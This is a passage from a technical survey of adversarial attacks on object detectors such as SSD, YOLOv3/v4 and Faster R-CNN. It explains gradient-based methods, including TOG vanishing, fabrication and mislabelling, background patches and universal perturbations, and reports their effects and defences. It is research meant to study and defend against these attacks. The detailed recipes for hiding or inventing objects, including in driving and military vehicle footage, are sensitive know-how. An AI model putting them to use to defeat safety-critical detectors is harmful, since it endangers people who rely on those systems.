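where gₖ is the gradient of the loss at location k with respect to all the pixels. The attacker doesn't need to compute these terms separately. Backpropagation starts from the slope of the loss at every prediction and works backwards through the layers. Where the paths from several predictions meet at one feature, it adds their contributions and passes on only the total.

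The backward pass therefore takes about the same compute whether the loss counts one candidate box or all of them. Computing separate gradients for SSD300's 8,732 boxes would take 8,732 backward passes, while computing their sum takes one. It follows from calculus alone that sharing computation across boxes saves compute in the attack as well as in detection. But the pass returns only the summed gradient g, so the attacker can't tell from it which locations a given pixel change would harm and which it would help.

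### How tiny changes add up

As with FGSM on any loss, a sign step raises the total loss, to first order, by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm of g, the sum of the absolute gradients. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved more generally, in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, that each type of budget has a matching gradient norm that determines this increase. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation is parallel to g and raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂.

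The L1 norm of the gradient can be large even when every entry is tiny. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced the sign step, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out that changing each of n inputs by ε can shift a linear output by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. A 300 × 300 pixel image has 270,000 channel values. If the gradient at each has a size of 0.0005, with values scaled from 0 to 1, a sign step of 8/255 raises the loss by about 4.2. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by only 0.008, because their effects mostly cancel.

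In tests on image classifiers, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that this first-order estimate closely matched the measured damage. The estimate seems less complete for detectors, because Chen and colleagues harmed SSD far more with ten small steps than with one full-sized step. If the loss were linear, the ten steps would have done no more harm than the single step.

### Locations that pull in opposite directions

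The first-order rise applies to the total. The loss at a single location k changes by

ε × Σᵢ sign(gᵢ) × gₖᵢ

where i runs over the channel values. The sign comes from the summed gradient, so this quantity can be negative. Take two locations, A and B, and an image with only four channel values. The gradients below give the change in loss per level of intensity, and the budget is eight levels.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Change in loss |
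|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at A | +0.04 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.80 |
| Gradient at B | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.16 |
| Summed gradient | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.64 |
| Sign step | +8 | +8 | −8 | +8 | |

The gradients conflict at the first two values and agree at the last two. Where they conflict, the step follows A's gradient because it is larger. A's loss rises as much as it would under an attack on A alone, but B's prediction improves, whereas an attack on B alone would have raised B's loss by 0.48.

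Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) described this competition between output pixels in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*. The loss in segmentation is also a sum over positions, and they wanted the network to output a segmentation of their choice. Pixels that already had the desired class kept contributing to the gradient and could counteract the changes needed elsewhere. Metzen and colleagues therefore set the loss to zero at any pixel that had reached the desired class with confidence above 0.75.

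Conflict also arises between the parts of the loss at a single location. Zhang and Wang found this for classification and localisation in SSD. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) added objectness to the comparison, using YOLOv4, and mapped the perturbed images in a similar way. Images perturbed with the objectness loss partly overlapped with those perturbed with the classification loss and those perturbed with the localisation loss, but the latter two groups didn't overlap with each other. Like Zhang and Wang's map, this one is only suggestive.

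Conflict might even make a network with more outputs harder to attack. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, treated each output as a task and asked how the gradient of the average loss shrinks as the number of tasks M grows. They assumed that the tasks' gradients have the same spread and a mean of zero. If every pair of gradients also has the same correlation ρ, their result says that vulnerability is proportional to

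√( (1 + (M − 1) × ρ) / M )

For M unrelated tasks, the average loss is 1/√M times as vulnerable as the loss of a single task. With 8,732 unrelated boxes, that would be about 1%. But a correlation of 0.1 raises this to 32%, and adding more boxes then hardly lowers it.

To test this, Mao and colleagues attacked random subsets of a trained segmentation network's output pixels. As the subsets grew, the gradient of the average loss shrank and the network resisted attack better. Resistance improved fastest for small subsets, whose pixels tend to be far apart, and more slowly as the subsets included more near neighbours with correlated gradients. Training a network on extra tasks helped much less. When a street-scene network was trained only on segmentation, an attack reduced its segmentation score (mean IoU) from 44.8 to 15.8. With two additional tasks, the score was only 16.4 under an attack on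 all tasks at once.

Mao and colleagues didn't test detectors. The boxes on one object share most of their features, so their gradients are probably well correlated. This would explain how the loss-maximising attacks on SSD could bring mAP close to zero even if some of the gradients cancelled.

### How far a pixel's influence reaches

Which locations a pixel can affect depends on their receptive fields. The theoretical receptive field of a prediction is the region of the image that can influence it at all. With 3 × 3 filters moving one pixel at a time, each layer widens the field by two pixels, so 20 layers give a width of 41. Every detector's backbone also has layers that skip pixels, which make the field grow much faster.

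Pixels near the middle of the field matter far more than those at its edge, because more paths lead from them to the prediction. Along one dimension, after two layers of width three, the five pixels in the field have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed that, as layers accumulate, influence takes on the bell shape of a Gaussian. They called the region with a non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. For n layers with equal weights and filters of width k, the Gaussian has a standard deviation of

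√( n × (k² − 1) / 12 )

For 20 layers of width three, the standard deviation of the influence is 3.7 pixels, so most of the influence comes from the central 15 pixels of the 41-pixel theoretical field. The theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, n, but the effective field grows only in proportion to √n.

Luo and colleagues derived this for simplified networks and then measured real ones. They set the gradient to 1 at the central output and 0 at all others, then propagated it back to the image. In a segmentation network with a theoretical field of 505 × 505 pixels, the effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and almost 150 afterwards. The larger circle covers only 7% of the theoretical field, but the network has one output for every 16 pixels in each direction, so a circle of that size contains about 70 outputs. By symmetry, each pixel substantially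 influences about 70 outputs and faintly influences many more.

A detector's predictions therefore depend on the background around an object as well as the object itself. Training encourages this because surroundings help identify objects. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, tested how far this dependence extends, using patches with no limit on pixel changes. They placed a 100 × 100 pixel patch in the top-left corner of 416 × 416 pixel images and optimised it to make YOLOv2 miss one class. They used only images in which no object of that class touched the patch, and ignored false detections on the patch itself. The mean AP fell from 76.0 to 55.4. Neither a white patch nor a random noise patch had this effect.

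They also tested the receptive-field explanation in a nearly controlled way, by reducing the filters in YOLOv2's later layers to 1 × 1, which stops those layers from spreading information sideways. With one fixed patch per class for all images, the ordinary detector's score fell from 76.9 to 56.2, while the modified detector scored 59.6 with or without the patch. The modification also lowered accuracy on clean images by 17 points, so the two detectors differ in more than their receptive fields. Still, the complete loss of the patch's effect is strong evidence that the effect travels through the wide filters. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a defence against patches that hide objects, accordingly considers patches far from the object as well as those on or beside it.

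### Interference between neighbouring faces

Because receptive fields overlap, changing one pixel can harm several predictions, but a change meant for one object can also spoil the attack on another. Yang, Wiliem and colleagues (2018) measured this interference in *Using LIP to Gloss Over Faces in Single-Stage Face Detection Networks*. They attacked HR, a one-stage face detector with 25 sets of outputs for faces of different sizes, and tried to make it miss every face. Their basic attack summed the loss over all candidate boxes in all 25 sets. It then took 40 steps using the sign of the gradient, each changing pixels by one level, with a limit of 20 levels on the total change to any pixel.

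To isolate the interference, they pasted copies of a single face, 30 pixels wide, into a grid on a blank image, and repeated this for 50 faces. With one copy per image, the attack always succeeded. With 16 copies spaced 40 pixels apart, it removed 34% of the faces the detector had found, and with 81 copies, only 18%.

Spacing the 16 copies 160 pixels apart raised the success rate only to 39%. Wider spacing helped far more with DeepFool, an attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient. Its success rate rose from 68% at a spacing of 40 pixels to almost 100% at 80. The difference probably comes from the sign function, which turns even the faint gradients at pixels far from a face into full-sized changes.

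Yang and colleagues' remedy, Localized Instance Perturbation (LIP), computes a separate gradient for each face and keeps only the part inside that face's effective receptive field:

R = α × sign( Σᵢ Cᵢ × ∇ₓLᵢ )

Here Lᵢ is the loss for face i, and Cᵢ is a mask that equals 1 inside the field and 0 elsewhere. Each field is a square sized to hold 90% of the gradient's energy, 80 pixels wide for small faces and 140 for large ones. One version of LIP sums the loss over all candidate boxes on a face, and another uses only the box with the highest confidence. LP, a method that needs less computation, computes the summed gradient in one backward pass and then erases everything outside the faces' fields. This removes the changes between faces, but the gradient inside each field still includes contributions from neighbouring faces.

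With 81 copies, LP removed 51% of the faces and LIP removed more than 90%. The results on two face-detection benchmarks, FDDB and the more crowded WIDER FACE, were as follows.

| Attack | FDDB | WIDER FACE, easy | WIDER FACE, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7 | 92.4 | 77.3 |
| Whole image, summed gradient | 44.1 | 46.2 | 45.9 |
| LP | 4.8 | 30.1 | 29.3 |
| LIP, all boxes | 5.1 | 28.2 | 23.6 |
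| LIP, one box per face | 5.9 | 26.5 | 26.6 |

*Share of faces that the detector still finds, in per cent. Lower values mean a stronger attack.*

Most of the gain comes from erasing the changes outside the faces' fields, which requires no extra backward passes. Computing a separate gradient for each face adds a few points on WIDER FACE and nothing on FDDB, where images contain fewer faces. It also loses the main computational advantage of a summed loss, since an image with 81 faces needs 81 backward passes per step instead of one.

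Erasing part of a perturbation strengthens it, even though, to first order, the full sign step raises the summed loss by more than any cropped version can. Either the loss is so far from linear over 40 steps that this comparison no longer holds, or the full attack does reach a higher total loss but concentrates it on fewer faces. Yang and colleagues reported how many faces were still detected but not the loss at each, so their results don't distinguish these explanations. In both cases, the summed loss is an imperfect guide to how many objects an attack will hide.

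The effect also occurs with objects other than faces and in two-stage detectors. Yang and colleagues attacked the region proposal network of a Faster R-CNN on 300 COCO images averaging 15 objects each. Its average recall, measured against the detector's own output on clean images, was 7.9 after the whole-image attack and 2.2 after LP. Even the whole-image attack left little recall, so interference weakens an attack but doesn't necessarily stop it.

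### Changing only the background

Li, Bian and colleagues used the reach of receptive fields in the opposite way, by leaving the objects alone and changing only small patches of background. They ran the attack on 2,000 COCO images against eight one-stage detectors (versions of SSD, YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two relatives of SSD) and five versions of Faster R-CNN. For the latter they attacked the region proposal network. The attack minimises the sum of three losses:

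- The true-positive class loss covers boxes that have an IoU above 0.5 with an object and a score above 0.1 for its class. For each, it is −log(s), where s is the score of the strongest wrong class, so minimising it makes that class stronger.
- The true-positive shape loss covers the same boxes. It is exp(−E), where E is the sum of their squared offset errors, so it falls as the boxes move away from the objects.
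- The false-positive class loss covers boxes that touch no object but have an IoU above 0.1 with a patch. It is −log(s) for the strongest object class, and minimising it creates objects in the background.

The attack first groups nearby objects and gives each group three patches. Each patch starts at 0.2 times the size of an object. It is placed where the gradient is strongest, at least 0.2 times the longest object side away from the objects. At each step it grows in one direction by 2% of the image's shorter side. The attack stops after 250 steps, when no correct boxes remain, or when the distortion reaches a limit, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 8 levels for one-stage detectors and 4.5 for two-stage ones. The minimum distance applies to the initial patches. The published algorithm has no explicit rule to keep a growing patch off an object, so the final patches may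 be closer.

| Loss used | One-stage detectors | Two-stage detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 61.8 |
| None, random noise in the patches | 48.8 | 61.7 |
| True-positive class | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| True-positive shape | 34.4 | 43.5 |
| False-positive class | 30.7 | 49.8 |
| All three | 27.8 | 36.3 |

*Mean mAP over the eight one-stage and five two-stage detectors, in per cent, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.*

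With all three losses, mAP fell by a little over 40% in both groups. The one-stage detectors faced a looser distortion limit, so the two columns don't show which group is more robust. The loss for creating false objects was the most damaging single loss for one-stage detectors and the least damaging for two-stage ones, whose second stage can still reject a false proposal. Li, Bian and colleagues give a similar reason for the shape loss being weaker against two-stage detectors, which refine the boxes again.

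Adding the shape loss to the true-positive class loss gave one-stage detectors a mean of 37.0, almost the same as the class loss alone and worse for the attacker than the shape loss alone. Li, Bian and colleagues suggest that the combined attack reaches the distortion limit sooner. Another possible explanation comes from the formula. Once the offset errors add up to more than a few units, exp(−E) and its slope are close to zero, so the class loss determines the direction of the step. The small slope doesn't matter when the attack uses the shape loss alone, because the attack rescales each step to a fixed length.

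Li, Bian and colleagues ran further tests on the five two-stage detectors, and the results matched what effective receptive fields would predict. The damage faded as the patches moved away from the objects. The attack affected small objects most, since their receptive fields contain more background. With a ResNet-50 backbone, mAP fell from 20.1 to 2.7 for the smallest of four size groups, but only from 70.4 to 64.3 for the largest. Objects close together also needed fewer patches each, with an average of 1.2 in the most crowded images and 3 in the sparsest. They didn't report these tests for one-stage detectors, although the region proposal network works in much the same way as those detectors.

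### Hiding an object takes more boxes than inventing one

An object disappears only if every candidate box covering it falls below the confidence threshold or moves too far from the object to count as a match. If an attack defeats 19 of the 20 good boxes on a dog, the detector can still report the dog from the remaining box. A false detection appears if just one of thousands of background boxes rises above the threshold.

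Suppose an attack suppresses each of the 20 boxes with 90% probability, independently of the others. It then hides the dog only 12% of the time. If it also lifts each of 8,000 background boxes above the threshold with 0.1% probability, it creates at least one false object 99.97% of the time. Real boxes aren't independent. Boxes on the same object share features and tend to be suppressed together, which makes hiding the object easier than this calculation suggests. Background boxes can also rise together, which makes a false detection somewhat less likely.

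Background boxes outnumber object boxes, which favours inventing objects, but their scores start further from the detection threshold, which favours hiding real ones. With a threshold of 0.25, an object score of 0.9 must fall by 3.3 units on the raw scale, before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability, while a background score of 0.001 must rise by 5.8.

The counting argument is an inference, and the evidence from background patches supports it only weakly. The false-positive loss did the most damage to one-stage detectors, but it acted on boxes that overlapped the changed pixels, while the other two losses had to affect objects elsewhere in the image. mAP also combines missed objects and false detections in one score. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would use the same whole-image budget to cause each kind of error and count how often each attack succeeds.

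Making a detector report a nonexistent object of a chosen class is a stricter goal, since the attacker cannot use whichever class's score is easiest to raise. When Li, Bian and colleagues tried to create only people, the one-stage detectors' mAP fell by about 8%, compared with 38% when they allowed any class. They concluded that the targeted attack is harder, but mAP is a poor measure of its success. False detections of people directly lower the AP of only one of COCO's 80 classes, so even a detector that reported people everywhere could keep most of its mAP.

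## Attacks that make objects vanish, appear or change class, 2020 onwards

An attack that only raises a detector's training loss doesn't control which type of error the detector makes. In 2020, Chow and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose the error by changing the list of objects that the loss treats as correct, and by either raising or lowering the loss. They called this family of attacks Targeted adversarial Objectness Gradient (TOG). TOG doesn't depend on region proposals, so it works on YOLOv3 and SSD as well as on Faster R-CNN.

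### Four attacks from one loss

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, an earlier report on the same attacks, wrote out the loss for YOLOv3. Let Cᵢ be the objectness of candidate box i, and let mᵢ be 1 if the box is responsible for an object and 0 otherwise. Then

L_obj = − Σᵢ mᵢ × log(Cᵢ) − λ × Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) × log(1 − Cᵢ)

L = L_obj + Σᵢ mᵢ × (box error of i + class error of i)

where λ is a weight on the background boxes (a further weight, on the box error, is left out here). Each attack takes PGD steps of size s and returns the image to the budget with the projection Π:

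- **Untargeted:** x ← Π( x + s × sign(∇ₓ L(x, true objects)) )
- **Vanishing:** x ← Π( x − s × sign(∇ₓ L_obj(x, no objects)) )
- **Fabrication:** x ← Π( x + s × sign(∇ₓ L_obj(x, no objects)) )
- **Mislabelling:** x ← Π( x − s × sign(∇ₓ L(x, relabelled objects)) )

The untargeted attack moves the detector's output away from the correct answer in whichever direction raises the loss fastest. The mislabelling attack lowers the loss measured against a false set of detections that the attacker chooses. For example, the attacker can take the detected objects, change "stop sign" to "umbrella", and leave the rest alone. The box and objectness terms of the loss keep every box in place while the class term changes the label. In one of Chow and colleagues' examples, the detector reported the stop sign as an umbrella but still found the car beside it.

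For vanishing and fabrication, the attacker gives the loss an empty list of objects. Every mᵢ is then 0, so the box and class errors drop out, along with the part of the objectness loss that rewards finding objects. What remains is

L_obj(x, no objects) = − λ × Σᵢ log(1 − Cᵢ)

This loss is small when every location has low objectness and grows as more locations have high objectness, so an attack can lower it to remove detections or raise it to create them.

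### How one sign separates vanishing from fabrication

In a hypothetical example, a detector assigns objectness scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.02 to three locations in a clean image. The class probabilities are close to 1, so objectness alone determines which locations pass a confidence threshold of 0.25, and the detector reports two boxes. An attack then shifts the raw score at each location, before the sigmoid function, by four units.

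| Objectness, clean image | Loss for an empty scene | Slope of that loss | Objectness after vanishing | Objectness after fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.998 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.53 |

*The slope is with respect to the raw score. The weight λ is set to 1.*

The vanishing attack leaves no boxes above the threshold, and the fabrication attack leaves three. Both use the same gradient at the clean image, so their first steps are exact opposites, except where a pixel is already close to black or white. After that, their gradients diverge because they are computed on different images.

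Real attacks shift some scores more than others. The slope at each location equals its objectness, so the location at 0.9 has 45 times as much influence on the first step as the one at 0.02. This suits vanishing attacks, which weaken the strongest detection first and then the others. It suits fabrication less well, because the box with the most influence is one the detector already reports. However, background boxes can have a large combined influence when there are many of them. Ten thousand with an objectness of 0.001 have a combined slope of 10, about the same as 11 boxes at 0.9. The slope at a background box also grows as its objectness rises, so fabrication speeds up as it begins to succeed.

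If only the location at 0.9 holds a real object, the untargeted attack lowers objectness there and raises it at the other two. The loss at the object's location is −log(C), whose slope has a size of 1 − C, or 0.1, compared with 0.9 for the vanishing attack. An attacker who wants to hide a confident detection therefore gets a much stronger initial gradient by lowering the loss for an empty scene than by raising the loss for the true scene.

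The *TOG* report defined fabrication differently, as raising the whole loss against the detector's own detections. This makes the attack almost the same as the untargeted one and lowers objectness on the real objects. The later definition raises objectness everywhere, and it did more damage to all five one-stage models that Chow and colleagues tested. On SSD512, for example, the old version reduced mAP from a clean score of 79.83 to 8.34, while the new one reduced it to 0.50.

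### Results on YOLOv3 and SSD

Chow and colleagues used ten steps and an L∞ budget of about eight levels. They tested on PASCAL VOC 2007 and on 5,000 COCO images.

| Detector | Clean | Untargeted | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, likeliest class | Mislabelling, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet53 | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 71.84 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
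| SSD300 | 76.11 | 0.86 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD512 | 79.83 | 0.74 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet53, on COCO | 54.16 | 3.52 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 5.43 | 0.76 |

*mAP in per cent, on PASCAL VOC unless stated. Darknet53 and MobileNet are backbones. The mislabelling targets are the wrong classes with the highest and lowest scores on the clean image.*

Vanishing attacks worked less well on SSD than on YOLOv3. SSD has no objectness score, and its training loss keeps at most three background boxes for each box matched to an object. With an empty scene as the target, no boxes are matched, so the loss would keep no background boxes and would be zero. An attacker has to change the rule for selecting background boxes. Chow and colleagues explain their formulas using YOLOv3 and don't say what they did for SSD, so their choice of background boxes may account for some of the difference.

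A low mAP doesn't show which error an attack caused, so Chow and colleagues also defined a success rate for each targeted attack:

- For vanishing, it is the share of originally detected objects that no box covers any longer, whatever the box's class.
- For fabrication, it is the share of images in which the detector reports more boxes than before.
- For mislabelling, it is the share of originally detected objects that still have a well-placed box, now with the chosen wrong label.

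The fabrication measure is lenient, since one extra box in an image is enough to count as a success. It can also miss fabrications, because an attack that hides three objects and adds three false ones leaves the number of boxes unchanged.

Chow and colleagues reported success rates only for mislabelling attacks. Most objects took the chosen label when it was the most likely wrong class, but fewer than 80% did when it was the least likely. Nearly all objects still lost their correct label in the second case. Targeting the least likely class also gave the lower mAP on every detector, because mAP counts all wrong labels equally.

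Chow and colleagues counted detections from YOLOv3, SSD512 and Faster R-CNN at a range of confidence thresholds. Vanishing sharply reduced the count at every threshold, fabrication greatly increased it, and mislabelling left it almost unchanged. All three attacks brought mAP close to zero, but their different effects on the count matched what each was designed to do.

Ordinary detection took 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card. The untargeted attack took 0.39 to 1.02 seconds, including the final detection, and the targeted attacks on these detectors took 0.36 to 1.00 seconds, so an attacker who computes a new perturbation for every frame can't keep up with live video on that hardware.

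### A weaker result from a re-implementation

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) includes a second implementation of TOG, which did much less damage. On COCO, with ten steps and a slightly larger budget of ten levels, YOLOv3's mAP fell from 52.8 to 21.7 under the untargeted attack, 32.1 under vanishing and 38.3 under fabrication.

The perturbations weren't unusually small. Under the untargeted attack, the reported distortion corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 6.3 levels. But the new version followed TOG's written description and used a different software framework and different detector weights, so any of several details could explain the different results. The near-zero scores on YOLOv3 therefore depend on the implementation more than the original results suggest.

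The same experiment gives some support to the argument about slopes. After one step, the vanishing attack had done more damage than the untargeted attack, leaving an mAP of 39.9 compared with 45.0. After ten steps, the untargeted attack had done more damage. This would be expected if the untargeted attack's gradient is weak on confident detections and grows as their confidence falls.

TOG's fabrication attack also gives the attacker no control over what appears or where. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) set the stricter goal of creating an object of a chosen class at a chosen place. Against YOLOv5, TOG succeeded in only 0.2% of attempts on both COCO and the driving dataset BDD100K, while an attack designed for this goal succeeded in 99.8% on COCO and 98.3% on BDD100K. TOG's low score is weak evidence of how well it creates false boxes in general. The specialised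 attack shows that an attacker can make a detector report a particular false object almost every time if the loss specifies that object.

### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation avoids the delay, because the attacker computes it in advance and only has to add it to each frame. In the *TOG* report, Chow and colleagues trained such a pattern to make objects vanish. They added the current pattern to one training image at a time, computed a further change that lowered the loss for an empty scene, and added that change to the pattern. After each update, they clipped the pattern to the budget of about eight levels. They went through the 12,800 training images up to 50 times.

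| Detector | Clean | Vanishing, one perturbation per image | Vanishing, universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet53 | 83.43 | 0.31 | 14.16 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 72.51 | 0.58 | 20.44 |
| SSD300 | 78.09 | 5.58 | 31.80 |
| SSD512 | 79.83 | 9.90 | 46.17 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet53, on COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 12.73 |

*mAP in per cent, on PASCAL VOC unless stated.*

Training the pattern for YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone took eight hours. Adding it to an image then took 0.00136 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds to compute a separate vanishing perturbation. Training requires the detector's weights, so the attack is black-box only if the pattern also works on a detector the attacker has never had access to. Chow and colleagues nevertheless call it black-box because the attacker no longer needs the detector when applying the pattern.

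The pattern has to work wherever the objects are. It probably can because a convolutional detector applies the same filters at every location, so a texture that lowers objectness in one place tends to lower it elsewhere too. A perturbation computed for one image can also be tailored to the particular objects in it, which would explain why it does more damage.

*Adversarial Objectness Gradient Attacks in Real-time Object Detection Systems* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), the conference paper on TOG, kept the universal attack and added a version confined to a patch. *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2020) tried a method that doesn't require training on the attacked detector, using resized and stacked universal perturbations from another task against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

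Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, later tested TOG's universal attack under more varied conditions in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*. They trained YOLOv3 to find nine military and civilian vehicles in footage taken from 1,000 to 4,500 metres away. They then used daytime infrared video to train universal vanishing patterns with different perturbation budgets.

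| Budget, in levels | None | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP, in per cent | 59 | 39 | 18 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Most of the effect appeared between four and seven levels. At six levels, the detector still found 37% of the vehicles on average despite an mAP of 16, so a low mAP doesn't always mean the objects have vanished. Van Lier and colleagues chose eight levels for their other tests because the pattern became more visible from nine levels up.

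A pattern trained only on vehicles at 1,500 metres reduced the mean mAP at the other distances from 55 to 7. Random noise of the same maximum size left it at 55, and a shuffled version of the trained pattern lowered it only to 46, so the arrangement of the changes caused most of the drop. In another test, a pattern trained on two vehicle types reduced mAP on the other seven from 62 to 2 in daytime infrared, from 63 to 8 in infrared at night, and from 70 to 19 in visible light.

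These patterns worked much less well on footage from another camera or time of day. The daytime infrared pattern lowered mAP by only 39% on infrared footage at night and 29% on visible footage, while the visible-light pattern lowered it by 7% or less on infrared. Van Lier and colleagues had trained a separate YOLOv3 for each kind of footage, so these tests changed both the images and the network's weights, and the results don't show which change mattered more. The footage shows a small set of vehicles driving in circles at fixed distances, a much narrower range of images than PASCAL VOC. That may be why their patterns left less accuracy than those of Chow and colleagues.

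### Objectness compared with the other losses

TOG's vanishing and fabrication attacks rely on objectness alone. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Choi and Tian tested whether objectness is the most useful part of the loss to an attacker. They attacked YOLOv4 by raising its objectness, localisation or classification loss separately, or all three together, on driving images from KITTI, with three classes, and a subset of COCO with eight traffic-related classes. Unlike TOG's vanishing attack, their objectness attack raised the loss against the true objects, so it lowered objectness on objects and raised it on background.

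| Loss raised by the attack | KITTI, one step | KITTI, ten steps | COCO traffic, one step | COCO traffic, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 69.7 | 69.4 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| Classification | 70.5 | 70.5 | 62.9 | 62.5 |
| All three | 58.1 | 24.6 | 53.8 | 19.2 |
| Objectness | 52.8 | 24.3 | 53.7 | 19.0 |

*mAP in per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with a budget of eight levels. Clean scores were 80.1 on KITTI and 66.1 on COCO traffic.*

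The objectness loss accounts for almost all of the damage. With ten steps, raising it alone did slightly more damage than raising all three losses together, and the other two losses did little even at the full budget. The ten-step objectness attack did most of its damage with a budget of only two levels, which lowered mAP by 43 points on KITTI and 38 on COCO traffic.

This differs from the results on SSD, where attacking the classification loss alone brought mAP close to zero, because SSD's classification loss includes the background class. Raising that loss therefore affects whether SSD detects an object at all. YOLOv4 uses a separate objectness score for this, and its classification loss covers only boxes that are responsible for an object. The difference in the localisation results is harder to explain. One possible explanation is that SSD matches many boxes to each object, so an attack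 on its localisation loss disturbs them all, while a YOLO detector matches fewer, so neighbouring boxes can still detect the object.

Even the strongest attack left much more accuracy than TOG had left on YOLOv3. Choi and Tian took steps of one level, compared with about two in TOG, and used a different detector and different images. Their example images show many false boxes under the objectness attack. These boxes are consistent with the weak initial slope at confident objects. They may also help explain the remaining mAP, since false boxes reduce AP only if they score above some of the correct ones.

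### Training against the objectness attack

Choi and Tian then used these attacks for adversarial training. Zhang and Wang's rule keeps the more damaging of the classification and localisation perturbations, and Choi and Tian extended it with a third perturbation made with the objectness loss. They made each perturbation in a single step from a random starting point, with a budget of four levels. The detector learned from both the clean image and the most damaging of the three perturbed versions.

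They compared this with training on one type of perturbation at a time and tested each detector against the ten-step objectness attack at the same budget.

| Perturbations used in training | KITTI | COCO traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Localisation | 37.9 | 33.2 |
| Classification | 39.3 | 31.7 |
| Worse of those two (Zhang and Wang's method) | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| Sum of all three losses | 39.7 | 34.6 |
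| Worst of the three | 42.3 | 34.8 |
| Objectness | 49.4 | 33.3 |

*mAP in per cent under attack.*

On KITTI, the simplest use of objectness, training only on objectness perturbations, worked best. It gave 21 points more than ordinary training and 7 more than choosing the worst of the three. Choi and Tian suggest that the classification and localisation gradients conflict more on KITTI, so that training against one weakens the defence against the other.

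On COCO traffic, all the methods are within about three points of each other, and choosing the worst of three beat the plain sum of losses by only 0.2 points. The evidence for focusing on objectness therefore comes mainly from KITTI, which has three classes and fewer than 4,000 training images. Choi and Tian didn't report the trained detectors' scores on clean images, so their results don't show how much ordinary accuracy the detectors lost in becoming more robust.

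### Attacks on detectors without objectness

SSD and RetinaNet never had a separate objectness score, and recent YOLO versions have dropped it, so attacks on these detectors usually target the class scores instead. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* describes how vanishing attacks on them lower the object-class scores or raise the background score, while fabrication attacks raise the object-class scores.

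For SSD, the formula hardly changes. Its class probabilities sum to 1 with background included, so the loss for an empty scene is

− Σᵢ log(p_background,ᵢ) = − Σᵢ log(1 − total probability of all object classes at i)

This is the YOLOv3 formula with the total object probability in place of Cᵢ. SSD therefore has an implicit objectness score, although its network doesn't output one separately.

RetinaNet and the recent YOLO versions have no background class. They give each class an independent score between 0 and 1, and a location counts as empty when all of its class scores are low. With ordinary cross-entropy, the loss for an empty scene becomes

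− Σᵢ Σ_c log(1 − p_ic)

where p_ic is the score for class c at location i. To hide an object, the attacker must now push every class below the threshold, whereas lowering objectness suppresses all classes at once. This usually makes little difference, because few classes score highly at any one location.

Fabricating objects is more direct in detectors without an objectness score, because raising any single class score above the threshold creates a box and labels it. YOLOv3 multiplies objectness by class probability, so raising objectness to 0.9 at a location whose best class probability is 0.2 gives a final score of only 0.18, which is below a threshold of 0.25.

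When a detector scores each class independently, as YOLOv3 does, raising the "dog" score doesn't lower the "person" score. An attack that makes the detector label a person as a dog must therefore do both, or the detector may report two objects in the same place. In SSD, the class probabilities sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others.

RetinaNet presents a further difficulty because it is trained with focal loss. For an empty scene, the slopes of focal loss (with γ = 2 and ignoring the weight α) at scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.02 are about 1.1, 0.16 and 0.00002, compared with 0.9, 0.4 and 0.02 for cross-entropy. Focal loss therefore works well for vanishing but gives fabrication almost no gradient at low-scoring background locations. An attacker who wants false boxes there would do better to use cross-entropy instead.

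Some attacks use only the single highest class score. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes an attack that digitally places camouflage patterns on people in images to hide them from YOLOv10. An attack like this would once have minimised objectness. Since recent YOLO versions no longer compute it, the attack minimises the largest raw class score across both of the detector's heads. In terms of the raw scores z, the attack loss changes from a sum over locations to

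max over i and c of z_ic

With a maximum, the gradient passes only through the highest score, and the attack switches to the next one when that score falls below it. A sum includes every location at once.

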